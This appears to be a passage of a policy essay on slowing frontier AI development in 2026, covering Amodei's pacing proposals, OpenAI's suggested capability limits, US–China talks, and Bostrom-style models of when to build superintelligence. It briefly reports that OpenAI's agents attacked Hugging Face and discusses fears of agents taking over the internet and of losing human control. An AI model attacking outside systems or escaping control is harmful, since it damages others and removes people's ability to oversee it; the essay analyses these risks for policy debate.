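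The incentives are better than a coal company's in another respect, because an AI company that causes a catastrophe also suffers it. That gives it a selfish reason to stop, which a coal company never has. Suppose a company values winning the race at 10 and would lose 100 in a catastrophe. If rushing adds 5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, the expected loss is 5, which is less than the 10 from winning, so the company rushes. If rushing adds 15 points, the expected loss is 15, so it slows down whatever its rivals do.

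This helps only if the companies believe the risk is that large, and experts disagree widely about it. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying that 10 percent over twenty years would be a reasonable figure to give governments, but also that he really thinks the risk is above 50 percent. When estimates differ this much, the least worried company sets the pace, much as the country that wants the most cooling could set the temperature for everyone.

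### The attempt to slow down in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare.

A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) describes the tools as a way to slow AI if it ever becomes necessary.

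In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and said that companies must slow down now. He was worried that AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to control it. He was also worried by the July attack, and he feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

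1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments where the law would otherwise stop them.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

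Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. He argues that even one or two extra years now could greatly reduce the risk.

Altman and Elon Musk welcomed the essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has less to fear from a slowdown that keeps all companies in their relative positions, and Amodei himself says that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, though it doesn't make the proposal bad.

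Two agreements followed within weeks. At a summit in Washington on 25 September, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) describes the summit as "short on breakthroughs". The two governments used different names for the talks. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that the White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term "AI". He uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general, including existing systems.

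Four days later, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

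*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines a law for the companies that build the most advanced models. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company. It would also limit how fast AI could improve itself, by requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. Anthropic already runs a 14-day version of this wait, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

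On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety improved. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI vastly beyond our understanding "may also be beyond our control." They would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

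Such limits require a way to measure how capable a model is. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity alone would be a poor measure, because two models can predict text equally well even if further training has made one much better at planning or hacking. A company could therefore stay within such a limit and still build a far more capable model.

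The US government has so far preferred voluntary promises. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which may change what laws are possible.

| Measure | Who has accepted it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US–China talks and a channel for AI incidents | Both governments | Agreed, with no limits on AI |
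| Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Trump and six companies | Agreed, but voluntary |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Anthropic | Begun there, proposed as law for others |
| A wait before a new model helps build the next | Anthropic, for 14 days | Company policy, with a longer wait proposed as law |
| Limits on how far AI may exceed people | Nobody beyond OpenAI | Proposed |
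| International tools for slowing AI | Requested by employees | Proposed |

Governments moved quickly by their usual standards. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, while the United States and China agreed on their channel about nine weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. But they have agreed only on the parts that demand little of them. No agreement so far obliges anyone to slow down, and Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules. Barrett's theory would predict this of agreements that are easy to join.

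OpenAI's proposal is also in tension with the claim that we need superintelligence. People who make that claim want a mind far beyond ours because they think human minds have failed to solve problems like warming and war. If the limits worked, companies would not build such a mind until they could control it, and people would have to deal with those problems in the meantime.

### Risks that build up and risks we run once

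Waiting is also dangerous. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished risks that build up for as long as we remain in a dangerous situation from risks we run once, by taking a particular step. Nuclear war is a risk of the first kind, and building superintelligence is one of the second. A 0.1 percent annual risk of disaster adds up to a 63 percent chance over a thousand years. If superintelligence would end that risk, it may be worth running a larger risk once to build it.

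*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* calculates when to deploy superintelligence. It assumes that superintelligence, if it goes well, would completely remove the yearly risk of disaster. Its basic rule is that waiting another year is worthwhile as long as that year's preparation reduces the one-off risk of deployment by more than the risk of disaster during the year.

Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1 percent, building superintelligence today would carry a one-off risk of 20 percent, and each year of preparation cuts the remaining one-off risk by a tenth.

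| Years waited | One-off risk | Cut from waiting one more year (percentage points) | Is another year worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.0 | Yes |
| 10 | 7.0% | 0.70 | Yes |
| 20 | 2.4% | 0.24 | Yes |
| 29 | 0.94% | 0.09 | No |

Humanity should therefore wait 29 years, until the one-off risk has fallen just below 1 percent. Its chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is then about 96 percent, compared with 80 percent if it launches today.

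The result depends on researchers making progress during the wait. If they made none, waiting would only add to the danger. The result also depends heavily on how much of the yearly risk superintelligence would remove.

| Share of the yearly risk removed | One-off risk at which to build | Years to wait |
|---|---|---|
| All | About 1% | 29 |
| Half | About 0.5% | 36 |
| A tenth | About 0.1% | 51 |
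| None | Never, on these grounds | – |

A superintelligence that discovered cheap fusion power but left governments free to fight might remove only a little of the yearly risk. The less it removes, the longer we should wait. If it gave governments new weapons or new reasons to attack each other, it could raise the yearly risk. Better tools or treaties that reduce the risk of war would also make waiting safer.

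The model also shows why a divided world may build superintelligence too early. A government cares more about its own survival than about humanity's, and many things could destroy a government without causing human extinction. Suppose a government puts its own risk of being destroyed at 1 percent a year. By the same calculation, it should build when the one-off risk falls to about 9 percent, long before the rest of the world would want it to. Publishing safety research can then backfire. A discovery that cut the one-off risk from 12 percent to 8 percent could lead this government to build superintelligence at once.

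### Bostrom's case for not waiting long

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he hopes superintelligence would cure most of what kills them, including old age.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. With a 97 percent risk that it killed everyone at once, they would still expect 42 years (3 percent of 1,400), slightly more than they have now. If people gained only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97 percent to 33 percent.

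These figures compare building superintelligence now with never building it. When waiting makes it safer, Bostrom usually finds that a delay is worthwhile if the risk is high, but that it should last years rather than decades. An early launch is favoured if safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because a short wait is enough. He would often hurry until the system was ready and then pause for some months or a few years before fully using it, because researchers learn most once they can test the real system. Companies that slow down now, as Amodei proposes, would use up some of the time Bostrom would rather save for that later pause.

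He favors launching sooner than the previous model implies, mainly because he counts different deaths. A person with 40 years left has roughly a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, 25 times the extinction risk in the example. If safety improves at the same rate as before, that person is best off launching when the one-off risk is nearly 20 percent. Someone who cares only about people alive today would therefore launch almost at once, while someone who cares only about humanity's survival would wait 29 years.

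In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. The foreword to the online version warns that a decision about timing would have to take other important factors into account. Bostrom notes that interests differ even among people alive today. The old and the sick gain most from an early launch, while the young and comfortable lose less by waiting.

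His argument is also mostly about ageing. The wars of 2025 killed about as many people as die from all causes in a day and a half, so ending war, though worthwhile, adds little to the case for haste in his model. He acknowledges that a medical advance that slowed ageing without superintelligence would remove much of the urgency.

### What it would cost to enforce cooperation

Superintelligence would reduce the yearly risk more if it could enforce peace than if it only gave advice. The strongest case for building it soon is therefore also a case for a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single authority that nobody can challenge.

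Such an authority would concentrate power to an extreme degree. MacAskill and Moorhouse list "human takeover, by whoever controls superintelligence" among the dangers we should prepare for, separately from a takeover by the AI itself. They suggest spreading data centres and production of essential chip components among democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. But spreading these capabilities conflicts with one of the reasons for thinking AI is easy to control. If more countries can build superintelligence, it is harder for any one of them to rule the rest, but a safety treaty has to include more of them.

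Loss of consent would matter less where every country gains. If a singleton fined each of the 100 countries for failing to cut its emissions, all of them would end up better off than before, and they might well have voted for the fines. But when two peoples claim the same city, or countries disagree about who should lose rainfall, the singleton would have to choose between them. The losers couldn't vote it out, form an alliance against it or move somewhere it didn't rule.

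They also couldn't correct it if it was wrong. If any ruler has a 10 percent chance of being terrible, a world that often replaces its rulers will be badly governed about a tenth of the time, and will recover. With one permanent ruler, there is a 10 percent chance that the world will be badly governed forever. The average share of time under bad rule is the same, but nobody under a permanent ruler can learn from the mistake.

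Assadi's main worry in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* is that competition will push the world into a future almost nobody would have chosen, much as farming spread because it supported larger populations, even though early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers. Assadi suggests that a world government could prevent this. But AI could make a ruler's values last longer than they ever have. AI systems needn't age, and their owners could copy them and reset them if their goals drifted. Treatments for ageing could keep human leaders in office indefinitely. These methods would preserve bad values as well as good ones. Within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners, who might have waited far longer if he hadn't aged.

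A singleton could be less dangerous if people kept the power to overrule it. A democratic world republic, for example, could hold elections and reverse its mistakes. But before giving up their power, governments would have to agree on who votes, who commands the police and what the republic may never do. Governments that could agree on all this could probably also agree on a carbon tax.
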